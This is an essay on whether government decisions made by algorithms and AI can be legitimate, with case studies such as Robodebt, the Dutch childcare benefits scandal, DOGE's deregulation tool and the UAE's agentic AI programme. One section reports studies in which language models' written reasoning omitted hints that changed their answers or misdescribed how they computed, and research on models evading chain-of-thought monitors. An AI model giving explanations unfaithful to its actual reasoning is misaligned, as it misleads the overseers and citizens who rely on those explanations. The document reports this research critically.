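Danaher considers two responses. The first, resistance, would mean blocking or dismantling the systems. He doubts this is practical, because the systems are already part of how people live and work. He also thinks it would often be wrong. Tax offices are short of staff, for example, and an algorithm that finds evaders brings in money for public services. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and that some of the unease about it may come from a majority who benefit from that bias. Danaher doesn't fully accept this, since programmers can build their own biases into software, but he concludes that resistance might sacrifice fairness as well as efficiency.

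Accommodation would mean keeping the systems and finding another way for people to take part. One option is a legal right to human review, which European data law already included in 1995, with exceptions. Danaher objects that people can't meaningfully review a system that nobody can interpret. If only specialists can interpret it, claimants and judges will have to trust their interpretation.

Danaher is no more hopeful about the other options. Drugs or implants that improved people's thinking would at best bring more people up to the highest human level, which might still not be enough to understand the algorithms. Citizens could record officials, but the recordings wouldn't explain how an algorithm reached its result. Everyone could have an AI assistant to interpret the government's AI, but people would then depend on whoever designed the assistant. Danaher adds that the people who did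 best alongside chess computers were often not the strongest players, because strong players overruled the machine too much. Similarly, an AI assistant might work best for people who don't try to understand its advice.

His least pessimistic suggestion combines two of these. The law would allow only systems that the ablest people can understand, and mental enhancement would let everyone else understand them too. Such enhancement is still science fiction, but AI assistants, another of the options, have become ordinary. Someone who is refused a benefit can ask a language model to explain the letter and draft an appeal. This helps her, although the assistant can explain only what the agency discloses, and she may have no way to tell whether the explanation is correct.

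### Opaque officials and the duty to explain

Few citizens comprehend human government either. A claimant can't see her caseworker's reasoning, and hardly anyone has read the tax code. Danaher grants that people already defer to experts, but calls this a compromise that we should improve on if we can. If human agencies also fail the requirement in his first premise, the opacity of algorithms is no reason to prefer agencies, unless legitimacy requires a kind of comprehension that agencies can provide and algorithms can't.

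Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, describes a more modest kind of explanation. Officials must show what procedure they followed, what evidence they used, whether they treated like cases alike and who authorised them to decide, but they don't have to reveal their private motives. They owe this explanation to the whole political community as well as to the claimant, and a reasonably competent citizen should be able to follow it. Often they can explain the system rather than each decision. Lazar thinks algorithmic systems could meet these demands now, without anyone tracing every calculation inside them.

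Some automated decisions seem opaque only because the government has not disclosed the rule behind them. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme wrongly demanded money from benefit recipients after spreading their yearly income evenly over the year. The arithmetic was simple, and once a class action had exposed the rule, people could see that the government should not have applied it.

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr reached a similar conclusion about American law in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must supply an intelligible principle, and an algorithm needs a more exact objective than most statutes contain. Courts decide how fair a procedure must be by weighing the claimant's interest, the risk of error and the cost to the government, so a more accurate program has an advantage. An agency can also justify relying on a program by disclosing its purpose,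 data and test results. Coglianese and Lehr assume that officials stay in charge of the objective. Their argument shows that much machine learning could be lawful, but not that it is legitimate, since a legislature can pass unjust laws.

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) challenges Danaher more directly, arguing that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. Algorithms don't seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant sense, so standards designed for human rulers apply less strongly to them. Volkov concludes that critics need new grounds for calling rule by algorithm illegitimate.

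He seems right that opacity alone wrongs nobody. Most of us don't understand the models behind the weather forecast and don't mind. But somebody has to put an algorithm in charge. If a minister owes claimants an explanation and installs a program that can't give one, she fails in her duty, just as she would if she hired an official who refused to speak to them. Whether the program has duties of its own would matter only if no human could be blamed for using it.

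### When the machine gives its reasons

A typical risk-scoring program in 2016 produced a number, while a language model can produce a page of reasons in the claimant's language. If those are the real reasons for the decision, Danaher's second premise loses much of its support.

Several experiments from 2025 suggest that AI models' explanations of their answers often don't match how they reached them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how a smaller model added 36 and 59. One part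 of the network estimated the total while another found the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

A model's written reasoning may be more reliable when the model needs it to complete the task. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models struggled to hide what they were doing on tasks that required written reasoning. That is encouraging for difficult planning problems but less helpful for routine benefit claims, which a model could probably decide without writing anything down. All these results come from models that newer ones have replaced, so the rates may have changed.

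People also give reasons for their choices that didn't actually influence them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the far right and then praised its quality. When asked whether its position had influenced them, almost all said no.

Software has an advantage here, because a reviewer can run the same case again. Suppose a program refuses a claim and gives the applicant's savings of 20,000 euros as the reason. The reviewer changes only the savings, to 2,000 euros. If the program still refuses, the stated reason was at best incomplete. She can repeat this with 1,000 old cases, which no caseworker could decide again with a fresh mind. Lazar recommends such tests to check whether a system treats like cases alike, though he warns that they can miss discrimination,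 since a program can infer race from other details.

Plain-language reasons weaken the opacity premise if the agency tests them. Untested reasons may make matters worse, because a fluent explanation discourages people from looking further. Even well-tested reasons don't address the other half of Danaher's first premise, participation, because a claimant may understand a rule perfectly and still have had no part in making it.

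### Citizens as authors

Cristina Lafont's *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019) argues that people govern themselves only if they can, on reflection, endorse the laws they must obey as at least reasonable. Lafont accepts that citizens have to defer to others much of the time, but she objects to blind deference, where they must accept a decision with no real chance to examine or contest it. She finds it in proposals to give the last word to experts or to a randomly selected assembly of citizens, and in treating a majority vote as the end of the argument. These proposals seek better policy by bypassing the citizens who haven't been convinced. But policies depend on citizens' cooperation, so even an excellent evacuation rule will fail if half the town still thinks the flood warnings are a hoax.

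Algorithms offer another such shortcut, and values laundering can keep citizens from seeing that there is anything to contest. Convenience can also make citizens less active. If sensors report every pothole, residents no longer need to contact the council about them, and they lose one of their few occasions to tell it something.

Lafont's argument doesn't rule out algorithms that citizens can contest. A housing formula that tenants' groups have debated and the council can amend involves less blind deference than a housing officer's unexplained decision.

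Lazar also asks who has the right to decide. He imagines a town that uses a secret program to pick 100 litter wardens and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up rubbish. If she can't show that the town appointed her, it is hard to see why you should obey, even if the order is sensible. In a democracy, Lazar argues, the right to govern comes from the authorisation of the governed, and people can't give or withdraw authorisation for what they can't see. He notes that the head of the company behind COMPAS could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to prefer one idea of fairness to another, while no judge or legislator had that reach without going through proper procedures.

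Choosing a supplier of language models can amount to choosing values. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) reports a test of four models on moral dilemmas. In one, a doctor could save five patients by sacrificing another who would otherwise survive. Three of the models were quite willing to make the sacrifice, while Claude was very reluctant. A hospital authority that bought one of these models for triage would be taking a side on that dilemma, perhaps without anyone on its board having discussed it.

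A more demanding view, which goes back to Rousseau and which Habermas shares, is that free and equal citizens must themselves make the laws they live under. No large democracy literally achieves this. Engel points out that a single voter almost never decides an election and cannot verify that she had any influence on what the government then did. The demand makes more sense if it means that citizens have equal standing to propose, oppose and repeal laws. It then applies most strongly to aims and general rules, and allows a program to apply rules that citizens made and can change.

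### A perfect machine that nobody can dismiss

Imagine a machine that governs a town, always makes the best decision, and explains every decision clearly enough for any resident to follow. Nobody chose this machine or can dismiss it.

The neighbouring town has an identical machine, but its residents adopted it by vote and can dismiss it every four years, though they never do. Both towns build the same embankments and pay the same compensation. If legitimacy depended only on results and explanations, the two machines would have an equal right to rule. Many people will still feel that something is missing in the first town.

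Lazar would agree with them. He writes that you have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator just because he is a dictator, partly because power makes people unequal. That reason fits a human dictator better than a machine with no owner, because residents who are all equally subject to the machine need not be inferior to anybody. His appeal to collective self-determination still applies to the machine. He compares a person who understands her choices with one who follows an astrologer and is lucky. The residents of the first town are better off than the astrologer's client because they understand the decisions, but nobody consults them.

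A defender of the machine can reply that it would detect a change in what residents want and adjust. That may be enough if the public good is a sum of what people want. But if the public good comes partly from residents judging together, no machine that rules without them can be perfect in the way the example supposes.

The power to dismiss an authority seems more important to its legitimacy than having chosen it. Nobody alive voted to ratify the United States Constitution, but Americans can amend it, though with great difficulty. By the same standard, the legitimacy of a constitutional court is also open to question if its judges serve for life and its rulings are almost impossible to overturn.

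Letting voters dismiss the machine can lead to more deaths. Suppose it saves 100 lives a year compared with the officials it replaced, and that once in 50 years voters would dismiss it by mistake and take five years to bring it back. An additional 500 people would die during those five years. Lazar allows that a good enough end can justify undemocratic means, though something of moral value is still lost and the justification fails if less objectionable means would do about as well. Anyone who thinks democratic control should never be given up has to explain why keeping it is worth 500 deaths.

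But the calculation assumes a perfect machine. If a real one began to cause 100 more deaths a year than officials would, being unable to remove it for an extra five years would wipe out the entire saving in lives. Nobody could know in advance that this would never happen, so for real machines even the argument from results favours keeping the power to dismiss them.

### What citizens say they would accept

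Opinion surveys are often quoted as evidence about legitimacy, but their results vary with the question. In 2021 the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries whether they favoured replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. About 51% of the Europeans did. Some may have been expressing their opinion of politicians more than their trust in algorithms.

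Experiments that tell participants who makes a decision tend to find less enthusiasm for machines deciding alone. In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich assigned 572 people to read about EU decisions made by politicians, AI or both together.

| Aspect of legitimacy | How respondents rated the arrangements |
|---|---|
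| Citizens' access and participation | Politicians alone did best |
| The decision process | No difference between politicians alone and politicians with AI |
| The resulting policies | No difference between politicians alone and politicians with AI |

In *How Do Citizens Perceive the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Public Sector Decisions?* (2024), Tessa Haesevoets and colleagues found in three British studies that people tended to see AI as illegitimate when it was the only decision-maker, and wanted it to have considerably less weight than human decision-makers. But in *Who Is the Fairest of Them All?* (2020), Natali Helberger and colleagues asked 958 Dutch adults whether a person or AI would decide more fairly, and more of them chose AI. These findings are compatible, because someone can trust a program to treat two applicants alike and still not want it to decide what the applicants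 are entitled to.

Such surveys don't show whether people value influence for its own sake. A laboratory experiment that Engel describes comes closer, though it did not involve AI. Participants earned money through a tedious task and owed a 30% tax, which went to charity. They could pay to replace a random choice of charity with a vote. The more influence the vote gave them, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. But most also believed, correctly, that other participants would vote for charities they themselves found acceptable. Engel and his colleagues concluded that people mainly wanted influence to get the result they preferred. If voters are similar, many might give up influence to a machine that reliably gave them what they wanted.

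That would still be a finding about perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people think a decision-maker is entitled to rule. Jake Stone and Brent Mittelstadt complain in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) that writers on automated decisions often confuse this with legitimacy itself. Propaganda can make a tyrant popular without entitling him to rule, and a court may be entitled to make a ruling that most people hate. Perceptions still matter, because people who think they have been treated fairly are more likely to obey. But even if 90% of citizens were content to be ruled by a machine, Estlund would ask whether the other 10% had a reasonable objection.

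## What governments have handed to AI so far

Governments have announced AI systems that make public decisions more often than they have used them, and it is rarely clear from the announcements which step of a decision the software will take over. Writers on legitimacy, however, usually imagine a system that makes the decision itself.

### Half a government in two years

The largest promise comes from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which in April 2026 gave itself two years to move 50% of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, systems that pursue a goal through many steps and act on other systems with little human prompting. "It analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time," said the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*. Four months later, officials launched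 the policy and strategy part of the programme under the principle "human leads, AI enables", according to the news agency ANI in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

Both descriptions could be accurate if people set the aims and software handled only routine cases, but the programme goes well beyond those. In September the cabinet approved its own AI adviser. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) describes 32 AI assistants that will analyse policies and legislation, assess their likely impact, make recommendations and follow up on how officials carry out the cabinet's decisions. Of the six steps in a public decision, the assistants will handle the forecast, advice on the choice and part of the review, while ministers will still make the choice. But if ministers also rely on the adviser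 to report how its own recommendations turned out, they will be judging it on information it supplied.

On 25 November the cabinet approved a strategy for agentic AI and a shared platform called FedAI, on which federal bodies will build and run their systems. According to the state news agency WAM (2026), the government aims to

- move 50% of its operations, services and procedures to models supported by agentic AI;
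- train 80,000 federal employees;
- keep at least 90% of its agentic systems inside secure government infrastructure;
- cut the time needed to carry out operations and develop strategies by at least half;
- improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%.

The last target is unclear because WAM gives neither a definition nor a starting figure. It may mean 90% fewer errors, which would cut wrong decisions from 5,000 to 500 in every 100,000 at an office that already gets 95% of its cases right. Such an office could not become 90% more accurate. Speed is much easier to measure, and an official who has to halve processing times can do so by accepting the software's answers. None of the listed targets counts wrongful refusals or successful appeals.

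The 50% target is also vague. The National describes FedAI as a way to manage government processes "with little human intervention". But Mohamed Roushdy, the chief information officer of a finance company, told Computer Weekly that the target is achievable if it includes services that AI only assists, and that trust, governance and accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. If those services count, the government could reach 50% without AI making any decisions. The record so far consists mostly of approved plans, a platform with 17 partners, and an assistant called Mira, which people will be able to use for government services from March 2027.

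The UAE has no competitive national elections. The hereditary rulers of its seven emirates choose the president. The Federal National Council can only advise on laws, and of its 40 members, half are appointed and half are elected by citizens whom the rulers select. Voters have never had final authority, so AI can't take it from them. But AI could strengthen the rulers' control of their own administration, because software will usually carry out an order that civil servants might dislike and delay.

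### Albania's minister without tenders

Edi Rama originally promised to let Diella decide public tenders, which would have moved the choice of winning bids from officials to software. His critics asked who would answer for a mistake. His supporters could reply that software has no relatives to favor, which matters in a small country where, as Rama likes to say, everybody knows somebody.

The people who build and run the software may still favor relatives or friends, however. Special prosecutors have charged Mirlinda Karçanaj, the director of AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, and put her under house arrest. They allege that AKSHI managers took bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group, which won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. El País reports that the accusations also include kidnapping and intimidating a technology businessman to make him withdraw from a tender. These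 are still allegations, and El País (Uruguay) reports no sign that anyone used Diella itself for fraud.

Even a perfectly neutral program would not prevent an old form of corruption, in which an official writes a tender to suit one firm. Suppose a road maintenance tender requires twelve machines of a type only one local firm owns. Software that strictly applies the published criteria will give that firm the contract every time, and the record will show nothing improper.

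A September 2026 investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that it was still unclear what Diella, Albania's AI "minister", did in public tenders a year after its appointment, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The head of Albania's procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and that the technical specifications were barely finished. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, called Diella a standard electronic service with a human face and a name. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who would be responsible for Diella's decisions. Only its earlier role, helping citizens use the government's online portal, is well documented.

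In November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella on procurement. He also said that, contrary to the original idea, the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", and that anyone with concerns could check it by hand, as Albeu reported. If he keeps this promise, a losing bidder could find a wrongly added score, though she might not find out why the tender required twelve machines.

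### Deleting and drafting rules in Washington

The US inventory of federal AI uses for 2025 contains 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Caputo notes that 445 of them are "high-impact", a label that mainly applies where the software's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. The total includes projects at every stage, and agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818, about half, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The inventory omits some uses because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies certify many off-the-shelf products without listing each one.

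High-impact uses are supposed to come with safeguards, including independent review and a way to appeal. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally, found that about seven in ten agencies had reported nothing for each of these safeguards. The safeguards may exist anyway, but a citizen reading the inventory often can't tell who could reverse a decision against her.

The most ambitious American plans concern regulations, the binding rules that agencies make under powers from Congress. In July 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office first led by Elon Musk, was circulating a presentation about an AI tool to review some 200,000 federal regulations. Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, which relies on reporting by the Washington Post, says the tool had found that 100,000 of them could be eliminated. The tool had made "decisions" on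 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*.

FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* draws on documents released under freedom of information law to describe a process at the housing department. A tool called SweetREX would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule, lawyers would review its suggestions, and agency staff would make the final decision. But the instructions made elimination "the default case". Employees who wanted to keep a rule had to enter their reasons in a spreadsheet, while those who agreed to delete it didn't have to write anything.

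People at DOGE therefore chose the aim and the target measure. The software made a first choice that staff could refuse, though refusing put some burden on them. Staff had instructions to look for provisions that went beyond what Congress had legislated. That test doesn't show whether a provision does any good, since a handrail requirement that no statute mentions might still prevent many broken hips.

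It is not known whether the housing department repealed anything on the tool's advice, and the department's AI inventory doesn't list the tool. The presentation's claims about saving time are doubtful. They are based on the assumption that staff currently need 36 hours to review more than 100,000 public comments, or at most 1.3 seconds per comment. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that this work often took weeks.

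ProPublica reported in January 2026 that leaders of the U.S. Transportation Department planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini, a language model. At a demonstration for staff, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, though one attendee recalled that the sample document lacked the actual text of the regulation. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted a draft within 20 minutes and told colleagues, "We want good enough." A staff member briefed on the matter said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published. Staff would check the drafts, but the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

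Before a draft becomes law, the agency normally still has to consult the public and give its reasons. A 1983 Supreme Court decision about car safety established that agencies must give reasons for repeals too. In April 2025, President Trump weakened the duty to consult by telling agencies to skip public comment when repealing regulations they considered unlawful, wherever the law allowed an exception.

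*AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (SEJ, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also use AI on public comments, to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, and that former officials warn courts may overturn rules made with such tools. If one program writes a rule and another sorts the objections, the official who signs may have read little of either. This could be hard to prove later, because an agency's use of AI does not automatically create a federal record, according to Graham's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026).

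### Robodebt

The worst documented harm came from much simpler software. In 2015 Australia began testing Robodebt, a scheme to recover overpaid benefits. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office held only yearly totals. The program divided each person's yearly total by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for each fortnight.

Suppose a student earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year. In the second half she earns nothing and correctly receives a benefit of 500 dollars a fortnight. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100, the program calculates that she was entitled to only 50 dollars a fortnight. It then bills her for the other 450 for each of 13 fortnights, a total of 5,850 dollars that she does not owe.

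Officials had sometimes averaged incomes before, but they could also ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, often from years earlier, and if they couldn't, the department could rely on the average. The department went from carrying out about 20,000 reviews a year to starting up to 20,000 a week when the online system launched in 2016.

In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging incomes this way would require a change in the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet left this out. The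 commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. The commission also reported that the scheme, which was meant to save billions, had cost about 565 million dollars more than it recovered.

People could get individual decisions reversed, but for years this did not change the policy. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averages did not prove a debt. The department accepted those rulings without appealing, so no higher body issued a public ruling that would have applied to everyone. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, brought a test case in 2019, the department reduced her debt to zero before the court could rule. The government conceded only in the next case, that November.

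Ministers and senior officials were responsible for the aim of saving money, for the unlawful rule and for making recipients disprove their debts. Staff could have divided incomes by 26 without a computer, but automation made the scheme possible at this scale and removed the people who might have noticed that a student's wages stopped in June. The government eventually agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. At the old pace of 20,000 reviews a year, staff would have needed more than 23 years to raise that many, even if every review had produced a debt.

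### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Automation played a smaller part in the Netherlands. Dutch parents receive childcare benefits in advance and later have to show that they paid their own share of the cost. For years the tax authority read the law as all or nothing. A parent who received 10,000 euros but couldn't prove she had paid the last 300 euros of her share could have to repay the whole 10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed smaller repayments.

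From 2013 the tax authority also used a program that learned from past applications and gave each new one a risk score. Staff then checked the applications with the highest scores. They were not told why an application had scored high, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for this and other misuse of nationality data.

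Officials also singled out families without using the program. In 2014 they stopped payments to parents who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven, on a general suspicion of fraud, before examining each family's case. After an investigation, the national ombudsman condemned the treatment of 232 of these families in 2017.

A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and the tax authority. It also blamed parliament for passing a law that left too little room for individual circumstances, and the courts for upholding a harsh reading of that law for so long. Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, and his party won the election two months later. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

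Most of the financial damage came from the law and from how people read it, while the program helped decide who suffered it. Choosing parents at random would have avoided discrimination, but the parents chosen would still have faced ruin over a missing receipt. With a proportionate rule, a discriminatory program would still have wronged the parents it flagged, but many of them would have lost only some time and perhaps 300 euros.

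### Cash for poor villages in Togo

Togo had a better result. In 2020 its government wanted to send emergency cash to poor people during the pandemic, but it had no register of who was poor. For the rural part of its Novissi programme, it worked with researchers and the charity GiveDirectly. Software first used satellite images and survey data to find the 100 poorest cantons (small districts). It then used mobile phone records to estimate which subscribers there were poorest, and the government paid them through their phones.

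*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022), by Emily Aiken and colleagues, tested the method against surveys of how much people consumed. The method wrongly left out 4% to 21% fewer poor people than choosing recipients by area, the government's main alternative. It left out 9% to 35% more than methods that need a full register of households would have, but Togo had no such register and could hardly build one during the pandemic.

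The researchers helped design the system, so some caution is warranted, though they published the unfavourable comparison as well as the favourable one. The test also doesn't show that phone records are a good basis for welfare in general. People without phones got nothing, and the software still missed many of the poorest.

Togo's government set the aim of reaching the poorest people and decided to measure poverty by consumption. The software took over estimating poverty and applying the estimates to individuals. The government could change the cutoff or go back to paying by area. Because it was giving out new money, a mistake did not leave anyone with a false debt. It is less clear whether citizens had the final say, since one family has ruled Togo almost continuously since 1967 and critics dispute the fairness of its elections.

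### Who chose the aims

| Case | Steps that moved to software | Evidence so far | Who can refuse or reverse, or could |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Forecasts, advice, part of the review, many individual cases | Mostly approved plans and targets | Ministers and officials; voters have no say |
| Albania | Choosing winning bids | Promised, but no documented award | Officials; the government promises manual checks |
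| US deregulation | A first choice of rules to delete | Instructions and trials; no confirmed repeal at the housing department | Agency staff, then courts |
| Robodebt | Applying an averaging rule to cases | Court and royal commission findings | Recipients with payslips, a tribunal, ministers |
| Dutch benefits | Choosing whom to check | Findings by parliament and regulators | Tax officials, courts, parliament |
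| Togo | Estimating who is poor, selecting recipients | Evaluation against survey data | The government |

People chose the aim in all six cases. The Dutch program came closest to choosing its own, because officials used it to find incorrect applications and it learned from old cases which applicants to flag. But people had decided to look for fraud and to treat nationality as a sign of it.

In three of the six cases, software entrenched or hid an aim people in power had chosen. Robodebt turned a savings target into thousands of letters a week and made an unlawful assumption look like a routine tax calculation. In the Netherlands, a risk score hid the decision to treat foreigners as more suspect. At the US housing department, the software was set to favour deletion by default before anyone had argued for it. The public learned of this only because an advocacy group requested the documents.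 The UAE and Albania have not yet put enough into practice to judge, and in Togo the software served an aim the government had stated openly.

Six cases can't show how common this is, particularly since scandals and bold announcements attract more attention than programs that competently do routine work such as sorting the post.

Still, the same software can often serve opposite aims. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders discuss a US programme that pays companies to use AI to reject "wasteful" treatments under Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. They point out that officials could also have used AI to approve necessary treatment faster. Banning AI from the programme would leave the payments for rejecting treatment in place. In Australia, by contrast, doing the work by hand would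 have spared most of the victims, because the department could never have hired enough people to send the letters.

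## Whether human sign-off keeps people in charge

Albania, the UAE and the US housing department all gave assurances that people would check their AI systems' output or lead the process. This safeguard usually takes the form of human sign-off, a rule that a person must approve a machine's output before it takes effect. It appeals to governments because it seems to give them the software's speed while keeping a person who might notice a mistake, such as the program confusing one claimant with another.

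Officials and lawyers want sign-off to catch errors, make somebody answerable, and leave the purpose of the decision to human judgement. A procedure can do one of these and fail at the others. A clerk who recalculates every payment catches mistakes in the sums but has no say over the rule behind them. A minister who signs 500 unread files answers to parliament for all of them but catches no errors. A reviewer who checked only Robodebt's arithmetic would have approved an unlawful debt, because the program had correctly divided annual income by 26.

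### Automated decisions in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are needed for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human intervene. A benefits office would normally rely on an authorising law instead, and Article 22 then leaves it to that law to provide suitable safeguards.

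Many governments have adopted rules requiring human oversight of algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, though none of the seven defines it precisely.

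The word "solely" makes Article 22 easy to avoid, since an office can have somebody click "approve". European data protection authorities have responded with guidance that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman couldn't have got an explanation from anyone, because the lender didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan.

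The Court considered real authority as well as formal authority, which is better than only checking whether a person signed off. But it didn't say how strongly a lender must rely on a score before the rule applies. An official may follow a score in 95% of cases because they are rubber-stamping it or because the score is usually right.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A separate article requires the public body using the system to choose overseers with the necessary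 competence, training and authority. These rules describe a capable reviewer well, but Article 14 doesn't expressly require anyone to show that reviewers catch errors in practice.

Benefits offices also have longer to comply than they expected. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package* gives 2 August 2026 as the original start date for duties on high-risk systems that are not part of regulated products. An amending law, the AI omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

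The European Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR in a separate data omnibus. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the rewritten article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise between member states left the change out. In mid-July 2026, the Council and Parliament were still working on the package, and Article 22 still had the wording the EU adopted in 2016.

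### When overrides make decisions better

Suppose a program gives yes-or-no answers and gets a share *e* of them wrong. A reviewer overturns a share *h* of the wrong answers and a share *f* of the right ones. Overturning a wrong answer makes it right, and overturning a right one makes it wrong, so she improves the results only if

*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

If the program is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer improves accuracy only if she is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. Suppose she reviews 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and overturns 40% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. She corrects 40 answers but makes 180 right ones wrong, so accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. She does better than guessing, since she is twice as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, but she still lowers accuracy because there are nine times as many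 right answers. If the program were 99% accurate, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, and she would have far fewer errors to practise on.

The number of times a reviewer overrides the software is a poor measure of the quality of those overrides, though some regulators treat frequent agreement as a sign of rubber-stamping. Suppose a program gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. A reviewer who overturns 90% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones changes 99 answers and raises accuracy to about 98%. A reviewer who also changes 99 answers, but picks them at random, lowers accuracy to about 82%.

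The office can do much better by choosing what to review. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 answers are refusals, and 60 of those are wrong. If the reviewer who lowered accuracy to 76% reads only the refusals, she corrects 24 wrong ones and overturns 18 correct ones, so accuracy rises slightly, to 90.6%. Nobody checks the 40 wrong approvals, which is acceptable only if the office thinks that refusing an eligible person is worse than paying an ineligible one.

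She would also have more time for each case. An official with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 144 seconds for each, without breaks. If 30 of the 200 are refusals and she reads only those, she has 16 minutes for each. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say a reviewer needs time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest an output. More time helps little if the file contains only the information the program already had.

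### How well people review machines

Automation bias can make human reviewers accept wrong answers, and distrust of software can make them reject right ones. Green cites evidence of both. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

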